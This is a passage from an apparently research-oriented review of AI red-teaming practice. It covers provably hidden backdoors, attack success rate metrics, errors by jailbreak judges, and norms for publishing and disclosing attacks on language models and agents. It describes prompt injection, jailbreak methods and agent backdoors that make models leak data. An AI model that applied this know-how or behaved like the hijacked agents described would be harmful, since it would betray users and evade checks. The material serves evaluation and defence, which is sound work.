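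Their most general construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check to an existing classifier. The classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which the attacker can add by changing the input slightly. A black-box tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, as much of modern cryptography does. It does not cover white-box testers, who might notice the signature check.

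A further proof covers those testers, but only for certain simple ways of training a model. One, called random Fourier features, fills a network's first layer with random numbers and trains only the layer after it. The attacker draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer, so a tester who inspects all the weights and training data still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor.

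These results rule out a universal detector, so a clean result from any scanner can exclude only the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can find. As Yan and colleagues note, the results hold only under specific assumptions. They do not show that every backdoor is undetectable, and participants in the contests detected many. The second proof also does not cover a large language model with a backdoor from poisoned documents.

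The proofs concern detection and do not rule out other defences. For example, a buyer who supplies the random numbers for training would block the attack on random Fourier features. A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training on a model's internal activations that made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger. However, Reese and colleagues found that the removal methods in TrojAI could reduce the threat but not guarantee a clean model.

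## When can two attack success rates be compared?

In the 2026 public competition on indirect prompt injection, participants succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Both figures are attack success rates for the same campaign, one measured per attempt and the other per scenario. Comparing one model's per-attempt rate with another's per-scenario rate could make the second model look far easier to attack even if the two were equally robust.

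### Attempts, scenarios and budgets

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) calculates the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of test inputs that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates for jailbreaks usually count the attacker's goals instead. A researcher tries to get the model to fulfil each harmful request on a list, then reports the share it fulfilled. That share depends on how many tries each request gets, which papers often leave unclear.

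Suppose a test has n scenarios, and a single attempt at scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ. If every scenario gets the same number of attempts, the expected rate per attempt is:

ASR per attempt = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios that the attacker broke, however many attempts that took. ASR@k fixes the number of attempts at k. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k fail is (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so:

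ASR@k = (1/n) Σ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ]

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts breaks a scenario is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This assumes every scenario is equally hard. The table shows three sets of 100 scenarios, and each set has the same success rate per attempt.

| Scenarios | ASR per attempt | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 break in 1% of attempts | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
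| 10 break in 10% of attempts, 90 never break | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1 always breaks, 99 never break | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Readers can't calculate ASR@100 from the per-attempt success rate alone, so testers need to publish results for each scenario. NIST also advises testers to repeat attacks and look at results by task. In its agent hijacking experiments, repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, two attempts would have raised the average to 82%. Some tasks were therefore probably much harder than others, or repeated attempts tended to fail together.

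*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that jailbreaks worked on nearly every try for some harmful requests, only rarely for others, and never in 100 tries for a large share.

Running thousands of attempts per scenario is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the result from a smaller number. They assume that the pᵢ follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large k this gives:

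ASR@k ≈ 1 − C · k^(−α)

The constant C depends on α and β. A small α means that attacks rarely succeed in many scenarios, so the success rate rises slowly with more attempts. The best method used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1000 with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

Allowing more attempts can also change which attack looks better. Feng and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini, and the method that was behind after one attempt was ahead after 15.

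A beta distribution gives every scenario some chance of success, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as k grows. *Depth, Not Breadth* adds a share of requests that never succeed, which caps the predicted rate. Data from 100 attempts can't show which assumption is right, because a scenario where attacks succeed once in 1,000 attempts on average would produce no successes in 100 attempts about 90% of the time. Predictions far beyond the tested budget are therefore partly guesses. The formulas also don't apply to an attacker who learns from each failure, so testers have to measure ASR@k directly for adaptive attacks.

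### An unequal comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, had an ASR of 89%. GCG, which searches for text to add to the request, had an ASR of 31%. But Generation Exploitation counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request was harmful, while GCG was judged on a single response after its search. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

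One experiment tested how often an attacker can succeed by repetition alone. Each of 160 unmodified requests was sent to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, which makes the output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods reported a success rate of 88% for the best method on this model and under 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should show that it beats simple repetition with the same number of attempts.

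Raising the temperature had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR) for a single response, except at the highest settings. It lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it slightly from almost zero for others, so the average stayed about the same. With 49 responses per request, those small chances added up and the ASR rose. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) concludes that researchers need not report the target's temperature, because it changed the measured rates by at most 18 percentage points and in no consistent direction. That advice seems wrong for any test that counts a scenario as broken after one success in many attempts.

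### What has to match

Two rates can show which target is more robust, or which attack is stronger, only if little else differs between the tests.

| Condition | What should match | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | The same collection, in the same version | A newer version with harder scenarios makes an unchanged agent look safer |
| Attempts | The number per scenario, and whether one success is enough | One attack gets 392 chances and the other gets one |
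| Computing power | The attacker's total, including training and practice | A trained attacker looks cheap because the training is left out |
| Attacker's knowledge | Access to weights, instructions, tools and private reasoning | A rate reflects inside information that real attackers lack |
| Harness | Tools, system prompt, approval steps and turn limit | An approval step stops the attack and the model gets the credit |
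| Success check | The rule, the cutoff and the error rate on each target | The judge makes more mistakes on one target |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and related settings, for target and judge | More random output gives repeated attempts more chances |

Two success rates must also combine attempts in the same way to be comparable. Some researchers count a scenario as broken if any of several attacks works. Others report the success rate of the single best attack across all scenarios, which can never be higher and is often much lower. That rate will tend to fall on new scenarios if the researchers chose the best attack using the same scenarios they report results for.

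Even within one study, the choice of scenarios can make an ASR misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues note that nobody calibrates the difficulty of harmful requests across categories, so a model's ASR may be higher for "adult content" than for "crime" only because the adult content requests were easier. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a banking chatbot, whose ASR could be misleading if the tests are unrelated to finance.

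Of the resources an attack uses, researchers most easily overlook those that went into training the attacker. In SIRAJ, the test generator for LLM agents, Zhou and colleagues trained an attacker with 8 billion parameters that achieved a higher ASR than DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The small model takes much less computing power to run. But they first trained it on DeepSeek-R1's successful attacks, using test cases for 200 practice agents, and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-5-mini, which was also one of the models in the final test. Over thousands of tests, the training adds little per test, but for a single campaign it could take more resources than the small model saves. The same issue applies to GPT-Red's lead over human attackers, since OpenAI used an enormous amount of computing power to train it.

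Attack success rates are easier to compare when the cost of the attacks is also reported. *SecPO* (2026) describes a training method that cut the success rates of prompt injection attacks on Qwen3.6-27B by about a factor of ten. The average successful attack also took 227 queries, up from 109, and cost $34.90, up from $5.92. These averages exclude failed attacks, which attackers also pay for and which became more common, so the true dollar cost per success probably rose by more than this roughly sixfold increase.

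The procedure and budget for producing attacks should be the same for both targets, but the attack text can differ. An adaptive attacker will write different injections for different targets, and a fixed list favours whichever target has already trained on it.

### When the target can't do what the attacker wants

An agent that obeys an injection may still be unable to carry out the attacker's goal, as Debenedetti and colleagues saw with weak models. Testers can find these cases by giving the agent the goal as a direct request. If the agent can't carry it out, injected text that only asks for the same action will fail too.

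Let D be the share of scenarios in which the agent can perform the attacker's action. The ASR can't exceed D, and the rate among feasible scenarios is:

ASR among feasible scenarios = ASR / D

Suppose two agents both have an ASR of 27%, but one can perform 90% of the actions attackers want and the other only 30%. Attacks succeed in 30% of the scenarios the first agent is able to carry out and 90% of those the second is able to carry out. The second agent hardly resists, and it could become much less safe if its developer replaced the model with a more capable one. For someone deciding whether to use either agent today, however, the plain ASR of 27% is the relevant figure.

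The direct request can underestimate what an agent is able to do. An agent may refuse an openly harmful request that it could carry out, then comply when an injection disguises the purpose. It may also fail once by chance, so testers should ask several times. With step-by-step instructions from an attacker, it might do something that it couldn't work out from a simple request.

A more detailed success check can separate some of these cases. *AgentArmor* (2025), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, has a language model sort each run into one of four groups: the injection had no effect, the agent did only part of what the attacker wanted, it took the actions the attacker wanted but got the details wrong, or it completed the attack. ASR usually counts only the last group, even though an agent in the third group also obeyed the attacker and may have failed only because of an error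 such as a mistyped address.

### A review of how researchers define success

For many jailbreaks, no program can check the result, so somebody has to decide whether the text is harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers make that decision in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. In June 2025 they searched major AI, language processing and human-computer interaction venues, found 433 papers on red-teaming, and kept 76 after reading the abstracts and then the full texts.

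Of the 76 papers, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only 5 developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 adopted an earlier definition, 18 used an existing model to decide what counted as harmful, and 23 gave no definition. To score responses, 39 used a classifier, 35 a language-model judge, 14 a list of refusal phrases and 13 human labels. Many papers combined these methods.

Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of evaluator matters by having eight evaluators from the reviewed papers score the same 2,080 responses. The responses came from running two attacks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a popular collection. One attack was GCG, and the other edited the models' internal activity to suppress refusals. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses to GCG by hand, without seeing the evaluators' verdicts.

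They measured agreement with these labels using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Percentage agreement would be misleading here because the human labels contained only 48 successes. An evaluator that called every response harmless would agree with the labels 95% of the time but have a kappa of 0. The table gives the results for GCG.

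| Evaluator | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
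| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The choice of evaluator could change which model looked safer. Human labels showed no clear difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but the HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable and OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable. The HarmBench difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The HarmBench classifier missed many successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly ones that produced fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 harmless Llama 3 responses, 32 of which were refusals, mostly ones that mentioned bombs or weapons.

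The ASR also depended on the cutoff for success. It was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more on the 1–5 scale counted, and 1.3% when only a 5 did. Some of the reviewed papers use the stricter cutoff.

Some comparisons held under all eight evaluators. Suppressing refusals was always far more effective than GCG, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A large difference between two attacks is therefore fairly safe to report, but a difference of two or three points between models could come entirely from the evaluator.

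One person produced all the human labels, using a rule she wrote after a pilot round. For serious requests such as weapons, she counted steps towards the goal as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but she counted fake news as harmful only if it was plausible enough to cause harm. Another reasonable rule would give different kappas. The experiment also covers only two old models and only English requests, and it doesn't test how well judges recognise harmful actions by agents.

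### How judge errors distort a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues make perhaps the strongest argument against casual comparisons: even the same judge, applied to the same scenarios, can produce a false difference. Let a be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge catches and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result is:

Measured ASR = h · a + f · (1 − a)

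Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two targets, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first target, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured ASR is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured ASR is 46%. The 14-point gap comes only from the judge's different error rates on the two targets. Running more scenarios would narrow the confidence intervals without removing the gap, which would make it look more convincing.

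The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. In one jailbreak study, a judge based on fixed rules gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. The requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in one benchmark's "political activities" category and found only one for which complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. The researchers who wrote the requests had used them to report a success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

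A judge's false alarms inflate ASR more as the number of attempts grows. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless response 1% of the time, and its errors are independent, 100 harmless responses have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this with several thousand human labels and estimated a corrected ASR by multiplying the reported figure by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR, which sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, had the lowest ASR after correction.

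The correction is rough because it ignores successes that the judge missed. It may also discount a request with many flagged responses too heavily, since one real success is enough. It is more reliable to label several flagged responses per request, as the researchers also suggest.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges do little better than a coin flip, but people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many obvious refusals that any judge would get right. In the GCG test by Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses, and nearly all the disagreement was over 112 others. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Judges are mostly right about easy cases but poor at the ambiguous ones, which decide the ASR when successes are rare. Adding more judges may not help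 much, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which nearly all judges gave the same wrong answer.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting a jailbreak as successful only if the judge rates it harmful in all of k separate verdicts. Moving from one verdict to ten lowered ASRs by 12 to 24 percentage points. At a judge temperature of 0, repeating the verdict made no difference. At a temperature of 1, one attack's ten-verdict rate was 32% instead of 86%. The test set had only ten requests, so the exact figures are uncertain.

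Monteuuis and colleagues treat the lower numbers as more accurate, but their rule has the opposite bias and undercounts successful attacks. A judge that correctly recognises a harmful response 90% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 and checking a sample of verdicts by hand seems a better way to reduce the noise. Repeating the whole attack instead tests whether it works reliably, which matters to an attacker who gets only one chance.

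### Yardsticks for policies and backdoors

A policy usually has no list of forbidden actions, so testers measure how much worse it performs under attack. For a single agent, the usual measure is lost return, where the return is the total reward in an episode:

Lost return = average return without the attack − average return under attack

Losses in return can be compared directly within one game but not across games, because a point in Pong is not worth the same as a point in Space Invaders. Testers can divide the loss by the policy's normal return to get a percentage, but this is unreliable when the normal return is close to zero. They also need to compare the attack with random noise of the same size, since a policy that fails under any disturbance has a more general problem than weakness to that attack.

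In two-player games, testers report the attacker's win rate, which has to be compared with an ordinary opponent's. The adversarial blocker in You Shall Not Pass won 86% of its games, but an ordinary blocker already won 47%, so the attack added 39 percentage points. Against KataGo, even a 10% win rate would be remarkable for an adversary that loses to amateurs. Two win rates against KataGo are also comparable only if KataGo had the same search budget in both tests.

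For a backdoor, testers should report the triggered ASR, the clean performance and how often the hidden behaviour appears without the trigger, since a model that always misbehaves would have a triggered ASR of 100%. One backdoor is clearly more effective than another only if it does at least as well on every measure. The Chain-of-Trigger backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 97%, but the agent completed only 3% of its ordinary shopping tasks. Triggered ASRs can also have different units. The TrojDRL experiments counted game states in which the policy took the attacker's action, while the tests of data-stealing agents counted whole tasks.

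Attack success rates can't be used to rank RL agents, LLM agents and backdoored models against one another. The original cyclic adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, competition participants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an agent trained on poisoned records leaked data in 99.7% of triggered tasks. A high success rate on triggered tasks mainly shows that the attacker planted the backdoor well, so the 99.7% doesn't make the poisoned agent the weakest system. Its attacker had already tampered with its training, while the competition's participants could only plant text for the agent to read.

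In principle, someone could put the three on one scale by estimating the expected harm:

Expected harm = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × damage if it does

Red-teaming helps estimate only the middle term, and only for the access and budget in the threat model. The other two terms depend on where people use the system. Exploiting KataGo's weakness leads only to a lost board game, but a much lower attack success rate could be unacceptable for an agent that can send money.

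## How are attack results published, and what is held back?

Readers can compare two attack success rates only if both research teams publish their test conditions. But a complete account of an attack may also help someone repeat it on a system still in use. Researchers therefore have to decide how much to publish and whether to warn the developer first.

### What a publishable result contains

A report of an attack should start with the threat model. Damianakis and Psounis, for example, state what information their automated attacker, AutoPI, has when it writes a prompt injection. AutoPI is given the user's request and the attacker's goal, and after each attempt it can see the transcript and whether the attack worked. It does not have the target's weights, system prompt or any information about its defences. They call this threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely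 know so much, and warn that their results do not estimate real-world risk.

The report also needs the target's version and the dates of the tests. Developers change and retire hosted models, so the same product name may refer to a different model a few months later. Damianakis and Psounis record versions and dates for this reason, and they release all the injections AutoPI generated so that others can rescore them.

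A stated budget should include the computing time used to train the attacker. Climbing the Hill does not report this figure, so Damianakis and Psounis measured one stage of training themselves and estimated a minimum of about 78 processor-hours. Another attacker, AutoDojo, used about three times its share of computing power. Because it did not log individual attempts, Damianakis and Psounis could not tell which of its successes came within that share.

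Baselines show how much a new method improves on a fixed attack or simple repetition. Damianakis and Psounis also estimated a ceiling on the success rate by asking the target directly for each attacker's goal 50 times. Most earlier evaluations report no ceiling, leaving readers to assume it is 100%.

A paper needs to describe its success check in enough detail for others to criticise it. Dziemian and colleagues report that a program and a language model both checked 32 of the competition's 41 scenarios, while a program alone checked seven and a language model alone checked two. The language model scored each reply from 0 to 10 on set criteria, and an attack passed only if every score was above 7. Dziemian and colleagues say they chose that cutoff from experience with earlier competitions and did not test other values on the new data, so readers know to treat it with some caution.

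Researchers should report failures too. AutoPI can construct an injection in 132 ways, and 54 of them never appeared in a successful attack during its fullest search. Damianakis and Psounis add that the search stopped at its first success in each scenario, so it may not have reached some methods that would have worked.

Publishing code and data helps others repeat an experiment but does not guarantee that they can. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, examined 22 agent-attack studies that had released code, attack prompts, datasets or evaluation scripts. They caution that a public file may be incomplete or fail to run. They also found that results were harder to reproduce when records of the agent's state during a run were incomplete. An agent's next action may depend on its memory and files, so the attacker's text alone may not be enough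 to repeat a run.

Finally, an ethics statement should explain who could suffer from the experiment or its publication, and what the researchers did about it. In *FLARE-AI*, an International Conference on Machine Learning paper on how to report flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out dangers in their own proposal, such as that attackers would want to break into any central store of unfixed flaws. Their system therefore does not keep one. For an attack on a real product, the statement should also give the dates when the researchers found the flaw, told the developer and published, so that readers can tell whether the developer had a fair chance to respond.

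### Four decisions about release

Gray Swan AI, which ran the public competition on indirect prompt injection, published its test environment but few of the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks into a benchmark and made 95 of them public (about 3.5%). All 95 worked on Qwen, an open model, and none transferred to a closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open models, while UK AISI and CAISI received everything. Other researchers can request an evaluation on the full benchmark.

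The 95 public attacks pose little danger to the most widely used models, and for the same reason they reveal little about those models' weaknesses. The environment has been more useful. Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI and two rival attackers on its scenarios, and OpenAI built a replica to test GPT-Red. Both used newly written attacks. Outsiders cannot check the competition's scoring this way because they would need the original attack texts.

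Giving each developer only part of the data also withholds attacks it could learn from. The attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, for example, often worked on other companies' models. The two government institutes can see such patterns, but developers would learn of them only if the institutes passed the information on.

Damianakis and Psounis released far more: AutoPI's code, its configurations and all the attacks it generated. Releasing the attack texts probably adds little danger beyond releasing the code, since AutoPI needs no training and writes new injections for each scenario. Old texts may also stop working once a developer adds defences. When the researchers replayed successful injections on the same model behind three defences, only 2.6% to 8.3% worked again. An attacker who adapted to the defences would presumably do better.

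OpenAI published results from GPT-Red and sample conversations, but not the model itself. Wallace and colleagues also disclosed the flaws that GPT-Red had found in the office vending machine. New safeguards were still being tested when OpenAI announced the attack. Keeping GPT-Red private is easy to defend, but it prevents independent comparison. Damianakis and Psounis could test AutoPI against Climbing the Hill and PIMiner because the developers of both had released what was needed to run them.

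The security firm Dreadnode made a more questionable choice by publishing eight of the harmful outputs its attacks produced. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses attacks, runs them and scores the results. In the paper's case study, one operator used the agent to attack Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, and about 85% of the attacks succeeded. The eight outputs appear in the appendix under a content warning and include malicious software, a surveillance manual for stalkers and instructions for producing a lethal gas.

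According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, the agent ran 674 attacks in roughly three hours, and the paper printed outputs word for word. Dheekonda told the publication he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta beforehand. He said the work was mainly for awareness and research demonstration, and he had not checked whether later versions of Llama Scout resisted the same attacks.

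Advance notice would have helped Meta less than it would help the developer of a hosted model, because Meta cannot change copies already downloaded. Meta could still have used the findings in later versions. The printed outputs are a separate problem because a reader could misuse them without running Llama Scout. They do let readers check the scoring, which is useful because the same model, Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, both wrote and judged the attacks. Dreadnode could have kept most of that benefit by publishing redacted extracts and giving the full texts to a few independent reviewers.

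### Why coordinated disclosure suits software better

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the system's maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a tool for finding the kind of flaw that this process handles well. AgentFuzz searches an agent's code for places where a user's text can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command, without a proper check. A language model writes prompts that suit the application's functions. AgentFuzz scores these prompts by their meaning and by how close they bring the program to the dangerous operation, then rewrites the best ones until one triggers the flaw.

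AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown, high-risk flaws in 20 open-source agent applications. These led to 23 CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for publicly known security flaws. The public archive for its paper, *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025), contains the code and lists the version of each application tested. A later project, *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, searched 20 agents for flaws that let an attacker exhaust their resources. It found 36 such flaws in 16 of the agents, leading to 15 CVE identifiers.

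Each of these flaws is in a particular program's code, so the maintainer can fix it and users can install the new version. Anyone can use the CVE identifier to check whether they have the faulty version. Once a fix is available, publication does limited harm to people who update. Maintainers need that fix by the start of the conference, because USENIX, which published both papers, makes conference papers free to everyone once the event begins.

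A flaw in one model may affect several companies, because the same attack often works on different models. Whoever finds it has to work out which models it affects and contact each developer. Publishing the attack after only one developer has fixed the flaw could still put the others at risk. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would pass reports on to subscribers. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

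A complete fix for an attack may not exist, because new versions can get past retraining and filters. A waiting period before publication still gives the developer time to reduce the danger, perhaps by limiting what an agent can do without approval, but publication may never become entirely safe.

Developers' own policies reflect this difficulty. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies up to August 2025. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and that only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws specifically. The table shows how often those companies' policies accepted or excluded some common types of flaw.

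| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies clearly prefer flaws that resemble ordinary security holes. Google says in its policy that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible" and that they affect only the user's own session. OpenAI excludes some problems because it cannot fix them directly, and Meta excludes some that testers cannot reproduce consistently. Testers often don't get paid for reporting an excluded flaw, but someone may still read the report, since several companies have a separate channel for AI flaws.

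The person who published a backdoored model may also have planted the backdoor, so the tester should first tell the repository that hosts the model, which can remove it, rather than the publisher. Publishing the trigger would help other owners search their logs for signs of an attack, but it would also let anyone use the backdoor on copies still running.

### Protection for researchers and a common reporting form

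Researchers may hesitate to report a flaw if they broke a company's rules to find it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that leading companies' terms of service prohibit many of the tests that would reveal harmful behaviour. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. In informal discussions, researchers also said they shared sensitive results only with close contacts, or chose milder subjects to avoid trouble. Those discussions show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

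In their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. Criminals could claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies either let universities or non-profit organisations vet the accounts, or explain each suspension and offer an appeal.

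The US Department of Justice had already announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing. It also concerns security flaws, whereas the proposed safe harbour would cover any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, such as hateful output.

Some companies now offer legal protection. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that did not. The first group is about 32 companies, or one in eight of the 264 studied. These figures do not show whether the companies acted because of the 2024 proposal, or whether the companies also protect researchers' accounts.

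In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting flaws. One form had 53 fields and another had 7, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most collected the model's name but not the details developers need to reproduce a flaw, such as the version and whether the tester used the website or the programming interface. Someone who found a flaw in several developers' models had to fill in a different form for each.

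Their own system, also called FLARE-AI, produces one report that the reporter can send to many recipients. It builds on a 2025 paper that Longpre also led, accepts every kind of flaw, and has only six required fields. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

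OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design FLARE-AI, as did coordination bodies such as CERT, which handles software flaws that affect several vendors. Several of the organisations involved have committed to receiving reports through it. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, but nobody has yet measured whether the system produces more reports or faster fixes. It can send the same warning to ten developers but cannot require them to act on it.

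Governments have concentrated on incident reporting. The EU's AI Act requires incident reports for high-risk systems, although an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. *FLARE-AI* defines an incident as an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. Red teams usually find flaws before that happens, so a duty to report incidents would leave out most of their findings.

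### The dispute over openness

The best argument for openness is that outsiders often find mistakes the original researchers missed. Nasr and colleagues could hardly have tested 12 defences without published descriptions of them, and Chouldechova and colleagues could find flawed requests in a benchmark because the requests were public. Published attacks also help defenders, as the cyclic attack helped KataGo's developers improve their program's training.

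The case for withholding a tool is strongest when it works on new targets. Shahriar and colleagues found that attackers could misuse many red-teaming agents. Much of these agents' power comes from the harness, and the underlying model often refuses the same task when asked directly. Publishing the harness can therefore give people an ability they could not get from the model alone.

Dheekonda replies that the attack techniques in Dreadnode's system are already public, and that the larger risk is that defenders will fail to test their systems before attackers do. He also acknowledges that work that used to require programming skill now takes less effort. This weakens his argument, because many potential attackers may lack the skill or patience to assemble public techniques themselves. His argument also does not justify printing the harmful outputs, which are not techniques.

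Withholding attacks also keeps a test useful for longer, because developers cannot train their models on attacks they have not seen. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold new competitions every quarter because fixed security benchmarks go out of date quickly.

On this evidence, researchers should normally publish the threat model, the test environment, the scoring code and the results for each scenario. The reasons for secrecy apply mainly to attack texts that still work, trained attackers like GPT-Red and outputs that are dangerous in themselves. Affected developers need the working attacks, and so does at least one independent body that can check the developers' claims.

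Such an arrangement gives whoever controls access a lot of power. In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that researchers with contacts inside AI companies got into access programmes more easily, while others sometimes received no reply. Anyone who withholds attack data should therefore say who may apply to see it, how long a decision will take and when the data will become public.

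## How is coverage measured?

Damianakis and Psounis distinguish 132 ways of building a prompt injection. AgentDojo's fixed injection uses five of them. AutoPI, their automated attacker, tried all 132 against Qwen3.6-35B, and 78 worked at least once. A researcher could truthfully call any of these numbers "coverage", so readers need to know whether it means the attack types that a benchmark includes, those that a campaign tried, or those that succeeded.

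Measuring coverage requires a stated list to count against. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ different 50-token injections, so any campaign will have tried practically none of them. Testers therefore sort attacks into types and measure coverage over those types, and the result depends on how they define them.

### Public lists of attacks

Three widely used lists come from NIST, a public body, and the non-profits MITRE and OWASP. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, groups attacks partly by the attacker's goal. MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP, which works on software security, publishes one list of risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), who introduced their own taxonomy in *SoK*, observe that the three lists group attacks by different criteria and share little beyond the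 distinction between direct and indirect injection.

Broad lists like these can help a team planning a campaign notice that it has missed a whole kind of threat, such as data theft. They are less useful for measuring how thoroughly the team tested each kind. Prompt injection has been the top entry on OWASP's list for language-model applications since 2023, but it is a single entry, so a team can tick it off after trying one injection or ten thousand. NIST also lists specific techniques for direct injection, but its categories overlap, so one attack may count more than once.

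### An audit of six benchmarks

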